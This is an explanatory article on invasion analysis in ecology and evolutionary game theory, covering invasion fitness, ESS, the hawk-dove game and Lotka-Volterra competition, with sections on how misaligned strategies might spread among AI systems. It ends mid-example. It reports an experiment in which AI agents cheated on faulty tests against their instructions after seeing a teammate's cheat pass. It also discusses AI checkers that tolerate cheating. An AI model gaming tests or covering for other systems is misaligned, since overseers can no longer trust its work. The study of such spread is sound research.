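# Invasion when rare in ecology and evolutionary game theory, and what it implies for populations of AI systems

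## What it means to invade when rare

Invasion analysis is a set of mathematical methods for predicting whether a new type, initially rare, will increase or die out in a population dominated by another type. Ecologists use it to study which species can live together, and evolutionary biologists use it to predict which mutants will spread. The type that makes up nearly all of the population at first is called the *resident*, and the new type is called the *invader*. An invader need not be aggressive. It could be a plant that needs slightly less water than its neighbours.

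In 2026 several research groups applied this reasoning to populations of AI systems. Companies now run thousands of copies of a model at once, and many of them read and build on one another's work. A misaligned strategy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend, may start in only a handful of copies. The question of invasion is whether it dies out there or spreads to the rest.

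### A population that lives on one food

Suppose a resident population of animals lives on a single kind of food and its numbers hold steady. The residents have then eaten the food down to the level at which their births balance their deaths. If there were more food, they would multiply and eat it back down to that level, and if there were less, they would dwindle until it recovered. Suppose this level is 10 grams per square metre, and a mutant appears that needs only 8 grams for its births to balance its deaths. At the 10 grams the residents leave, the mutant's births exceed its deaths, so its descendants multiply.

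*How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?* (Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, 1992) states this as a general result. If a single food limits a stable population, mutants that can persist on less of it can always invade, provided that more food means more offspring over a lifetime. Once the mutants are common, they will eat the food down to 8 grams and the old residents will starve. We can tell whether the invasion will start without working out that later stage, because it depends only on the conditions the residents have set and how a newcomer fares in them.

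### Why rarity makes the problem easier

Two competing types are usually awkward to analyse, because each changes the conditions for the other. Rarity removes most of the difficulty. If one individual in 10,000 is a newcomer and individuals meet at random, about 9,999 of every 10,000 encounters are with residents, so it hardly matters how newcomers treat each other. So few newcomers also make no noticeable difference to the food supply or to anything else in the environment. Their number, m, then follows a simple equation:

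dm/dt = f(t) × m

Here f(t) is births minus deaths per newcomer under the conditions the resident has set at time t. The equation is linear because f does not depend on m, so twice as many newcomers produce twice as much growth. *Resident-invader dynamics of similar strategies in fluctuating environments* points out that the equation holds only while the newcomers are rare.

Metz and colleagues assume that lasting or preferential interactions among individuals are negligible. If newcomers stay close to their relatives or seek out their own kind, they meet each other often even when they are rare, and the invasion calculation has to include those meetings.

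### The definition of invasion fitness

Conditions rarely stand still, so a newcomer may do well one season and badly the next. Metz and colleagues therefore define fitness as a long-run average of the logarithm of population growth:

invasion fitness = the limit, as T becomes very large, of [ln N(T) − ln N(0)] / T

N(T) is the newcomer's population size at time T in the resident's environment, as projected by the linear equation, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the environment has no lasting trend, then under very general conditions this average converges to a single number, whatever the ages, sizes or locations of the first newcomers.

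The logarithm is needed because growth multiplies from week to week. Suppose a type grows by 50% in good weeks and shrinks by 40% in bad ones, and the two alternate. Each pair of weeks multiplies the population by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the type eventually dies out. The average of the logarithms is negative, about −0.05 a week, even though the plain average of the percentages is a gain of 5% a week.

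Metz and Geritz (2016) observe in *Frequency dependence 3.0* that resident populations neither go extinct nor explode, so the same measure is zero for a resident. If the resident's numbers always stay between a lower bound a and an upper bound b, then ln N(T) − ln N(0) is at most ln b − ln a in absolute value. Dividing by T therefore gives a value that approaches zero as T grows. This holds even if the resident's numbers cycle or fluctuate chaotically.

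Newcomers therefore dwindle away if their invasion fitness is negative and can increase if it is positive, although the first few may still die by accident. Some authors use the factor by which the newcomers multiply in each time step instead of its logarithm, which makes the threshold one rather than zero. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, describes this factor as the fitness of the newcomer's whole lineage, averaged over all the circumstances its members encounter. Invasion fitness also connects ecology with game theory, where a strategy that no rare alternative can invade is called an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS.

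### From a growth rate to a share of the population

A positive growth rate says little about how long an invasion will take. For that it helps to work with odds. If p is the invader's share of the population, the odds p/(1 − p) are the number of invaders per resident. Let invaders grow at a constant rate and residents at another, and call the difference between the two rates s. Dividing one exponential by the other gives

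p(t)/(1 − p(t)) = p(0)/(1 − p(0)) × e^(st)

So a constant advantage multiplies the odds by the same factor in every period. The share follows an S-shaped logistic curve, as Chevin (2010) explains for laboratory microbes in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the same formula and each cell line's growth rate to predict how the lines will compete.

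Suppose an invader starts as 1 in 10,000 of the population and has an advantage of 5% a week (s = 0.05). Its starting odds are 1 to 9,999, and after t weeks they have grown by a factor of e^(0.05t). It reaches half of the population when the odds are 1 to 1, so e^(0.05t) = 9,999. This gives t = ln(9,999)/0.05, or about 184 weeks.

| Invader's share | Weeks since the start |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 |
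| 0.1% | 46 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 10% | 140 |
| 50% | 184 |
| 90% | 228 |
| 99% | 276 |

The invader takes three and a half years to reach a majority, and for the first half of that time it makes up less than 1% of the population. A random sample of 100 individuals taken during that period would contain, on average, no more than one invader. The invader later grows from 10% to 90% of the population in 88 weeks.

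Real advantages can be much larger. *Analyzing the emerging patterns of SARS‐CoV‐2 Omicron subvariants* reports that XBB, a variant of the COVID-19 virus, had a weekly growth advantage of 28% over the other variants then circulating. At that rate, a variant would go from 1 in 10,000 infections to half of them in about 37 weeks.

The formula works this well only while s stays constant, and often it doesn't. *Frequency dependence* means that the success of a type changes with how common it is. For example, an animal that steals food does well among animals that find their own, but badly in a population of thieves. Crowding can change s too. In one of Chevin's simulations, two genotypes multiply by 1.08 and 1.09 per generation when there is room, but both have the same maximum population of 100,000. The faster one gains ground while the population is growing, but its advantage shrinks towards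 zero as the population fills up. The growth rate in an empty habitat is therefore a poor guide to invasion fitness, which depends on the conditions that an established resident creates.

### Growing in numbers and growing in share

When the resident's numbers are steady, an invader that grows in number also grows in share. When the resident's numbers are rising or falling, an invader can grow in one without growing in the other. For example, if residents decline by 10% a week and invaders by 5%, the invaders' share rises, but both types will go extinct if the decline continues.

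Epidemiologists deal with this problem routinely. In *Inferring variant-specific effective reproduction numbers from combined case and sequencing data*, Figgins and Bedford (2026) note that a virus variant can cause more infections even as its share of them falls, and can gain share without causing more infections. They combined genetic sequences with case counts from 34 US states to separate growth in share from growth in infections. They estimate that the Delta variant was spreading fast in May 2021, before its effect was noticeable in total case counts, because earlier variants were receding.

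The difference between a strategy's share and its absolute number matters for AI because the total number of systems may be growing quickly. If the number of AI systems doubles every year while the number with some misaligned strategy grows by half, the strategy's share falls by a quarter each year even though the number of misaligned systems keeps rising. The share matters for some risks, for instance when honest systems check the work of others, but the absolute number may matter more for risks such as attacks on outside computers.

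### Testing the invasion in both directions

Invasion fitness describes only the start of the contest. To learn more about how it ends, researchers swap the roles and ask whether the old resident could invade a population made up of the newcomer. There are four possible results:

- If the newcomer can invade and the old resident cannot invade back, the newcomer normally takes over.
- If the newcomer cannot invade but the resident could invade it, the resident keeps its place.
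- If each can invade the other, which ecologists call *mutual invasibility*, both persist, because whichever becomes rare starts to grow again.
- If neither can invade the other, there is a *priority effect*, and whichever type is established first stays.

The Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of competition between species, can produce all four. The last two require frequency dependence. Metz and Geritz propose calling a model frequency independent only when its types can be ranked by which can invade which, and they consider such models extremely rare when the biology is realistic. Three types may have no such ranking, as in rock, paper, scissors.

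Ecologists rely heavily on the two-way test. *The Invasion Criterion* (2019) identifies it as a common thread in recent ecological theory, but notes that researchers underuse the straightforward methods for carrying it out. The test is also known to fail in some cases. *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models* (2026) describes spatial models in which invasion criteria do not correctly predict coexistence, and in which two species can coexist stably and still make it easier for a third to invade.

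### Three ways for a type of AI system to spread

Animals become more common by having offspring. A type of AI system can become more common in at least three ways. A person or another AI system can copy it by starting new instances with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). It can receive more computing power, so that it does more of the work while the number of systems stays the same. It can also convert existing systems, which change their behaviour after contact with it.

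Which of these counts as population growth depends on the unit. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an AI instance as a fixed quantum of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large deployed model is therefore several instances, and population size measures computing power. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count active systems instead. A controller and its subagents are one unit if they act as one system, and acquiring compute or copying weights adds to the population only when it results in another active system that can help to add more. Doubling an agent's computing power therefore increases the population under Lo and Zhao's definition but not under Crawley and Tanaka's. Crawley and Tanaka do include conversion, since a system that is already running can be recruited into the population.

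Conversion is the route least like biological reproduction, and it can be fast. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This happened without any copying or retraining. Counting the running systems would not have revealed the change, because conversion leaves the total the same.

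The invasion equation can still cover all this. Metz and Geritz require only that newcomers go through an early phase of nearly exponential growth. In the simplest case, a count of active misaligned systems grows at

dm/dt = (copying rate + conversion rate − removal rate) × m

where the removal rate is the rate at which people or other systems find the misaligned ones and shut them down or correct them. The strategy can invade if copying and conversion together outpace removal. If one misaligned system alone can convert nobody, but several together can, the conversion rate depends on m and the equation is no longer linear.

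### What the method takes for granted

Three assumptions carry most of the weight, and experiments with organisms and AI agents can test how much depends on each.

The invader has to be rare. A mutation normally begins in one individual, but a developer can put a new model on thousands of machines in a day. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. A flaw that all of those agents shared would have been common from the start.

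Invasion analysis requires a settled resident population. The standard theory assumes that newcomers arrive so rarely that the fate of one is decided before the next appears, a condition Van Cleve spells out. Lo and Zhao put one cycle of AI training and deployment at three months to a year. If each cycle replaces the resident, that would happen between three and fourteen times in the 184 weeks an invader with a 5% weekly advantage needs to reach half of the population. Each replacement could change the sign of the invader's invasion fitness.

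An invader's descendants count as invaders only if they inherit its traits faithfully. Metz (2006), in *Fitness*, lists clonal reproduction among the conditions for a general definition of invasion fitness. Copies of a model's weights can meet that condition better than any animal does, but Lo and Zhao point out that how faithfully a policy passes from one AI generation to the next depends on design. AI systems might also pass on what they learn in use, a possibility that Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research highlights in its account of work by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. Researchers disagree about how close present systems are to Darwinian evolution. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer a critic who shares their concern about uncontrolled evolution but thinks they overstate how near it is.

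Early evidence is mixed on whether behaviour that agents pick up from each other is inherited. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing in the shared record. Among agents whose first record had shown a teammate's cheat passing, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect was lost in the handover.

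## Theory of contests between strategies

An animal's success in a fight depends on its opponent's behaviour as well as its own, so whether a new way of fighting can invade depends on how the residents fight. Evolutionary game theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with such cases. It treats each type as a *strategy*, a rule for how to act in every situation that may arise, and measures success by a *payoff*, the change in the expected number of offspring from an encounter.

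The players in these contests need not reason about their strategies. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that successful strategies can spread by inheritance, learning, copying or even infection. The same mathematics can therefore describe conversion, in which existing individuals change type.

### The evolutionarily stable strategy

The theory began as an attempt to explain why animals hold back in fights. Males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Biologists usually explained this restraint as a benefit to the species, since fights to the death would threaten the species' survival. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked instead whether restraint could benefit the individual, and introduced the evolutionarily stable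 strategy (ESS), a strategy that no rare alternative can invade, to answer the question.

To make this exact, write E(A, B) for the average payoff to an individual that plays A against an opponent that plays B. Suppose a small share ε of the population plays the invading strategy B, everyone else plays the resident strategy A, and individuals meet at random. The average payoffs are then

W(A) = (1 − ε) E(A, A) + ε E(A, B)

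W(B) = (1 − ε) E(B, A) + ε E(B, B)

and the resident's advantage is

W(A) − W(B) = (1 − ε) [E(A, A) − E(B, A)] + ε [E(A, B) − E(B, B)]

When ε is tiny, the first bracket decides the sign unless it is exactly zero, in which case the second bracket decides. So A is an ESS if, for every alternative B, either

1. E(A, A) > E(B, A), or
2. E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) derives the two conditions for a resident strategy to resist invasion as follows. Under the first, the invader does worse against residents than residents do against each other, so its invasion fitness is negative. The second applies when the invader does exactly as well against residents as they do against each other. Such an invader can become more common by chance, and invaders then start to meet each other, so the resident is safe only if it does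 better against invaders than invaders do against each other.

Both conditions apply to invaders that are sufficiently rare. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (2026) defines an ESS as a resident strategy to which every alternative loses when the alternative's share of the population is below some threshold. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this threshold the invasion barrier. A strategy that enters above its barrier can win against an ESS.

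### The replicator equation

The ESS conditions tell us whether an invasion can start, but not how the shares change afterwards. Taylor and Jonker (1978) modelled that process with what is now known as the *replicator equation*:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Wᵢ − W̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, Wᵢ is that strategy's average payoff in the current population, and W̄ is the average payoff of everyone. A strategy gains ground if it earns more than the average. With only two strategies, the equation becomes

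dx/dt = x(1 − x)(W₁ − W₂)

If the difference in payoffs is constant, the solution is again the logistic curve. In contests the difference usually changes with x, so the invasion may slow down, stop or speed up.

The hawk-dove game is the simplest example. Two animals compete for a resource. Winning it adds V to an animal's payoff, and a serious injury subtracts C. A Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove only displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. If V is 20 and C is 50, two Hawks that meet each have an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 50, so their average payoff is −15.

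| Payoff to | Against Hawk | Against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −15 | V = 20 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 10 |

Among Doves, a rare Hawk earns 20 while the residents earn 10, so Hawks can invade. But among Hawks, a rare Dove earns 0 while the residents lose 15, so Doves can invade too. This is mutual invasibility, and neither pure strategy is an ESS. If h is the share of Hawks, their advantage over Doves is

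W(Hawk) − W(Dove) = [−15h + 20(1 − h)] − 10(1 − h) = 10 − 25h

Hawks become more common when h, their share of the population, is below 0.4 and less common when it is above. The population settles at 40% Hawks, which is V/C, the value of the prize divided by the harm from losing a fight. If V is greater than C, the prize is worth the risk and everyone escalates.

At the stable mix, each animal earns 6 on average, although each would earn 10 if all were Doves. Natural selection does not prevent this loss, because a Dove that switched to Hawk in an all-Dove population would earn more.

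The same result could come from identical animals that each escalate 40% of the time. This mixed strategy is an ESS only because it meets the second condition. Against an opponent that escalates with probability 0.4, every strategy earns 6, so every invader ties with the resident. But against an invader that escalates with any other probability q, the resident always earns more than the invader does against its own kind, by 25(0.4 − q)².

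### Five ways to fight

Maynard Smith and Price tested richer strategies by computer. In their simulation an animal could make conventional moves, make dangerous ones or retreat. Each dangerous move had a 10% chance of causing serious injury. Winning was worth 60 points, serious injury cost 100 and a scratch cost 2, and short contests brought up to 20 points for the time and energy saved. There were five strategies:

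- Mouse never makes a dangerous move, and flees at once from an opponent that does.
- Hawk makes only dangerous moves.
- Bully attacks first, but backs down if its opponent fights back.
- Retaliator fights conventionally, but answers a dangerous move with another.
- Prober-Retaliator behaves much like Retaliator, but has a 5% chance of trying a dangerous move when its opponent has not made one. It presses on if the opponent does not hit back and stops if it does.

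They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing and obtained the following average payoffs. Each row gives what the five strategies earn against the opponent named on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| Hawk | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
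| Retaliator | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| Prober-Retaliator | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

We read along the resident's row to see what can invade it. A rare Hawk among Mice earns 80.0, while the Mice earn 29.0 from each other, so Hawk invades. A rare Hawk among Retaliators earns −18.1, while the Retaliators earn 29.0 from each other, so Hawk cannot invade. Retaliators are willing to fight dangerously, but they rarely do because hardly any opponent starts a dangerous fight with them.

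Setting W(A) equal to W(B) for Hawk and Retaliator gives an invasion barrier of ε = 47.1/49.9, so Hawks would do better than Retaliators only if they made up more than about 94% of a population of the two.

This protection depends on the consequences of fighting and retreating. Maynard Smith and Price note that Hawk becomes an ESS if a single dangerous move injures the opponent 90% of the time, because whoever strikes first then usually wins. Hawk also becomes the best strategy if retreating unhurt reduces fitness as much as a serious injury, as it might for an animal that fights only once in its life.

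### How tolerance lets exploiters in

Retaliator does not quite meet Maynard Smith and Price's own definition of an ESS, although they call it one and remark that Mouse does equally well against it. Mouse and Retaliator both earn 29.0 against Retaliator, so they tie on the first condition, and both earn 29.0 against Mouse, so they also tie on the second. The two behave identically when nobody attacks, so the share of Mice can drift up by chance.

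The Mice do no harm themselves, but they change what other strategies can earn. Suppose Mice make up a share m of the population and the rest are Retaliators, who earn 29.0 whomever they meet. A rare Prober-Retaliator earns

26.9(1 − m) + 56.7m = 26.9 + 29.8m

This exceeds 29.0 when m is greater than 2.1/29.8, or about 7%. Maynard Smith and Price give the same figure and add that a real population always contains young, old, sick and injured animals that behave like Mice whatever their genes, so some tolerance may be permanent.

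The threshold has a simple general form. Let *loss* be how much less an exploiter earns against retaliators than the residents do, and *gain* how much more it earns against tolerant individuals. Then

minimum share of tolerant individuals = loss / (loss + gain)

The threshold is 25% for Bully and 48% for Hawk. Prober-Retaliator needs far fewer Mice because it attacks only occasionally and gives up when the opponent hits back, so it loses just 2.1 points against Retaliators. A cautious exploiter can therefore invade a population with too few Mice for a reckless one to succeed.

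As Prober-Retaliators spread, the Mice they exploit decline, because a Mouse earns 17.2 against a Prober-Retaliator while a Retaliator earns 23.1. Once Mice fall below about 4% in a population of Prober-Retaliators, Retaliators again do better than Prober-Retaliators. Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981), in *Selfregulation of Behaviour in Animal Societies*, applied the replicator equation to the same five characters with simplified payoffs and described such a cycle. Mice drift into a population of Retaliators until Hawks, Bullies or probers can enter, and eventually the population returns to Retaliators. If a long contest reduces payoff by more than the prize is worth, Bullies and Retaliators instead coexist stably in their model, and the Bullies keep the Mice out.

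### Cooperators and defectors

Cooperation can be invaded in the same way. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose first that each pair meets only once and that pairs form at random. In a population of cooperators, the residents earn 3 and a rare defector earns 4, so the defector invades. If d is the share of defectors, cooperators earn 3 − 3d and defectors earn 4 − 3d. Defectors always earn exactly 1 point more, so their share follows the logistic curve toward 1. As it rises, the average payoff falls from 3 to 1. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 0 while they earn 1, so it cannot invade, and defection is an ESS.

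Repeated meetings allow players to retaliate. The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. If each round has a 75% chance of leading to another, a pair plays four rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 12 each. A defector facing tit-for-tat earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 7, so it cannot invade.

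Unconditional cooperators can drift in, however, because among tit-for-tat players they behave identically and also earn 12. A defector earns 16 against an unconditional cooperator. By the formula above, with a loss of 5 and a gain of 4, defectors can invade once unconditional cooperators exceed 5/9 of the population, or about 56%.

García and van Veelen use the term *indirect invasion* for cases where a neutral mutant, which does as well as the residents, drifts into a population and gives a second mutant an advantage. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) lays the mathematical groundwork by classifying strategies by whether they are vulnerable to such invasions. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma is vulnerable if the game is likely enough to continue.

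The second mutant may be more or less cooperative than the resident strategy. Among defectors, a strategy that defects first and then copies its opponent also behaves just as the residents do and earns the same payoff. If this copying strategy becomes common enough, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds can invade. In García and van Veelen's simulations of 512 and 1,024 players, whose strategies could grow to any length, populations moved back and forth between cooperation and defection.

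A population of AI systems that check each other's work could have the same weakness. As long as no system cheats, those that would report cheating behave the same as those that would ignore it. If checking takes time or computing power, the tolerant systems have a small but steady advantage, so their share would rise by selection and not only by chance.

### Whether evolution reaches a stable strategy

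Metz and colleagues describe ESSs as traps for evolution, because a population that reaches a given ESS stays there but may never reach it. One reason it may not is that a game can have several ESSs. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, notes that the starting mix of strategies then determines which one the population reaches.

Among the five fighting strategies, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable, according to Maynard Smith and Parker, who credit the finding to Gale and Eaves (1975). With the payoffs in the table, this mixture is about 58% Hawks and 42% Bullies, who earn 20.4 each. A rare Mouse earns 19.5 there, a rare Prober-Retaliator 13.6 and a rare Retaliator 11.4, so none of them can invade. The animals would earn more, 29.0 each, if all of them were Retaliators, but a few Retaliators cannot spread in the mixture. The mixture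 therefore persists if it is established first, which is a priority effect.

Other games have no ESS. In rock-paper-scissors, each strategy loses to another, so the population cycles among the three. Hofbauer and Sigmund show an example in which a loss subtracts 1 from a player's payoff and a win adds only 0.55. The swings grow until nearly everyone plays the same strategy, then nearly everyone plays the next one, and so on.

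Some traits vary by degree, such as how much an animal contributes to a common effort. For these traits, Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching of the evolutionary tree*, assume that offspring are copies of their parent except for small, rare mutations. If all residents have trait value x, small mutations in one direction will usually succeed and those in the other will fail, so the population moves step by step in the successful direction. At certain values of x, which they call *singular strategies*, selection favors neither direction.

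For each such value, we can ask whether nearby mutants can invade residents who have it, and whether a population that starts nearby moves towards it. Three simple formulas for the invasion fitness of trait y among residents with trait x show that the two answers are independent. In each formula, the singular strategy is zero.

| Invasion fitness of y among x | Can mutants invade at zero? | Does the population approach zero? | Outcome |
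|---|---|---|---|
| x² − y² | No | Yes | The population arrives and stays |
| (y − x)(2x − y) | No | No | Zero is an ESS, but the population moves away |
| (y − x)(y − 2x) | Yes | Yes | The population arrives and then splits |

Under the second formula, if all residents have trait 0, a mutant with trait y has an invasion fitness of −y², so no mutant can invade. But if the residents have trait 1, a mutant with trait 0.9 has an invasion fitness of −0.11 and fails, while one with trait 1.1 has an invasion fitness of 0.09 and can spread. Each successful invasion moves the population further from zero.

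A singular strategy that resists invasion and also attracts nearby populations is called a *continuously stable strategy*. Only this kind of ESS is a likely end point of gradual change. In AI systems, a well-behaved strategy could therefore resist rare deviations even though training and selection would not produce it from a slightly different starting strategy.

The third formula leads to *evolutionary branching*. A uniform population evolves towards zero until types on opposite sides of zero can each invade the other, and both persist. Mutants between the two types then fail while more extreme ones succeed, so the types grow further apart. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025) describes how branching can turn a population of moderate contributors into coexisting high and low investors. A lasting minority of low contributors can therefore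 arise within a uniform population through a series of small changes.

### Population size, chance and missing strategies

The replicator equation treats the population as infinitely large, so luck averages out. In a finite population, a good mutant can die out by chance and a harmful one can spread. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) studies finite populations on networks and finds that results can also differ from the classical theory when individuals have few neighbours. In a coordination game with three strategies, where players do best by matching each other, one strategy can lose the resistance to invasion it has in the classical theory. In a version of rock, paper, scissors, paper can gain resistance to both rivals.

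Chance can still affect evolution in a large population. When a hawk-dove population as a whole escalates at the stable rate, all strategies earn the same, so little stops individual strategies from changing. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) considers populations in which some types escalate more often than the stable rate and others less often. Selection still favours mutants closer to that rate, but its strength relative to chance stays below a fixed limit however large the population is. Individual strategies can therefore drift far from the stable rate.

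A more basic limit, which Maynard Smith and Parker point out, is that we can show a strategy is an ESS only against a specified set of alternatives. If Maynard Smith and Price had left Bully and Prober-Retaliator out of their simulation, Retaliators would have appeared safe until Mice reached 48% of the population. Adding one cautious exploiter lowers that threshold to 7%.

Even the solution of the hawk-dove game depends on which strategies are considered. Suppose one contestant always arrives first, and a new strategy escalates when it arrives first and retreats when it arrives second. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the V/C mix is then no longer an ESS, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a fight. With V = 20 and C = 50, the new strategy earns 6 while rare, the same as the residents. But two players of the new strategy never fight each other and earn 10 on average, while a resident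 that meets one of them earns only 4. The newcomers' advantage grows as they become more common, and once established they can keep out both Hawks and Doves.

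## Theory of competition for shared resources

Two types can compete without ever meeting, because each uses up food, space or light that the other needs. Ecologists usually model this with the *Lotka-Volterra equations*, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s. The replicator equation tracks only each type's share of the population. The Lotka-Volterra equations track how many of each type there are:

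dn₁/dt = n₁ (a₁ − b₁₁n₁ − b₁₂n₂)

dn₂/dt = n₂ (a₂ − b₂₁n₁ − b₂₂n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the population densities of the two types, and the expression in brackets is the growth rate per individual. The term a is the *intrinsic growth rate*, which is births minus deaths without crowding. Each b measures competitive pressure. The coefficient b₁₂ is how much one unit of type 2 lowers type 1's growth rate, and b₁₁ is how much one unit of type 1 lowers it. The resources do not appear in the equations, but b₁₂ and b₂₁ are small if the two types eat different foods and about as large as b₁₁ and b₂₂ if they eat the same food in the same way.

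### Invasion fitness between two competitors

Suppose only type 2 is present. It stops growing when a₂ = b₂₂n₂, so it settles at a density of a₂/b₂₂. Now a few individuals of type 1 arrive. Their own density is close to zero, so the term b₁₁n₁ drops out, and each of them multiplies at the rate a₁ − b₁₂ × a₂/b₂₂. In general, the invasion fitness of type i among residents of type j is

fᵢⱼ = aᵢ − (bᵢⱼ/bⱼⱼ) aⱼ

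A newcomer's growth rate when rare is its growth rate in an empty habitat minus the pressure from the resident at its settled density. A resident that grows fast or tolerates crowding by its own kind settles at a high density, which makes it hard to invade.

Suppose both types have a = 1 and b₁₁ = b₂₂ = 1, so that either type alone settles at a density of 1. Only the pressure between the types varies.

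| Pressure of 2 on 1 (b₁₂) | Pressure of 1 on 2 (b₂₁) | f₁₂ | f₂₁ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Both persist |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | The established type stays |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | Type 1 replaces type 2 |

When the competition coefficient is 0.8 in both directions, each type can invade the other, and each settles at a density n of about 0.56, the solution of n = 1 − 0.8n. Their combined density of 1.11 is higher than either reaches alone, because the resources they use do not overlap completely.

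When both competition coefficients are 0.8, type 1's growth rate minus type 2's is 0.2(n₂ − n₁), so the rarer type's share always rises. When both are 1.2, the difference is 0.2(n₁ − n₂), so the more numerous type's share rises instead. This second case is a priority effect, which a newcomer can overcome only by arriving in greater numbers than the resident has.

In the last case, type 1's advantage is 0.2(n₁ + n₂). The total density stays at 1, so the advantage is a constant 0.2 and type 1's share follows the logistic curve. It grows from 1 in 10,000 to half the population in about 46 units of time.

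### Niche overlap and fitness ratio

Ecologists often restate these results in terms of how similar two types are and how unequal they are. Barabás, D’Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson’s coexistence theory*, review a body of work by the ecologist Peter Chesson that uses two measures for this:

niche overlap: ρ = √(b₁₂b₂₁ / b₁₁b₂₂)

fitness ratio: κ = (a₁/a₂) × √(b₂₂b₂₁ / b₁₁b₁₂)

Niche overlap measures how strongly the types compete with each other relative to how strongly each competes with itself. It is zero if the types do not affect each other, and one if, on average, they harm each other as much as themselves. The fitness ratio combines type 1's advantage in intrinsic growth with its advantage in withstanding competition. Barabás and colleagues prefer to call the ratio a competitive advantage, because "fitness" already has another meaning in evolutionary biology.

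The two types coexist if

ρ < κ < 1/ρ

The left-hand inequality is equivalent to f₁₂ > 0, and the right-hand one to f₂₁ > 0. If each type exerts a pressure of 0.8 on the other, the overlap is 0.8 and the types coexist at any fitness ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. If they differ only in intrinsic growth, they can coexist only if neither grows more than 25% faster than the other.

When each type exerts a pressure of 1.2 on the other, the overlap is 1.2 and no fitness ratio allows coexistence. A priority effect occurs if the ratio lies between 0.83 and 1.2. Outside that range, the stronger type wins even if it arrives second. In the last case in the table, the overlap is 0.98, so coexistence requires a ratio between 0.98 and 1.02. The actual ratio is 1.22, so type 1 takes over.

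Barabás and colleagues warn that almost any change in a population alters both niche overlap and the fitness ratio. Suppose that in the last case type 2 puts only half as much pressure on type 1, so that b₁₂ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Niche overlap drops from 0.98 to 0.69, which widens the range of fitness ratios that allow coexistence to between 0.69 and 1.44. But the fitness ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.73, so type 2 still dies out. Its invasion fitness remains −0.2 because it does not depend on b₁₂.

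### Why mutual invasibility is not always enough

Mutual invasibility guarantees coexistence for two Lotka-Volterra competitors. Johnson and Hastings (2022), in *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, explain that the same is true of any two species whose per-capita growth rates always fall as numbers rise. Each species can then live alone, so the other always has a settled resident population to invade.

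Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins proposed in 1967 that the same test would work for any number of species. Researchers would remove each species in turn, let the populations of the others settle, and check whether the missing species could grow from small numbers. If every species passed, all of them would coexist. Early users knew this was only a rule of thumb. Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025), in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, quote a warning from the period that the test's validity had "not yet been proven".

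The ability of each species to increase when rare is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence. Species can coexist without it, most simply when there is an Allee effect, meaning that individuals do worse when their species is rare. Two such species may persist together at high densities even though neither could recover after becoming rare.

Species can also fail the test without any Allee effect. With three competitors, removing one leaves two, and those two may be unable to live together. Barabás and colleagues give an example in which the intrinsic growth rates are 0.55, 0.61 and 0.42 and every type puts a pressure of 1 on itself. The pressures between types are as follows:

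| Pressure on | From type 1 | From type 2 | From type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | – | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Type 2 | 0.8 | – | 1.5 |
| Type 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | – |

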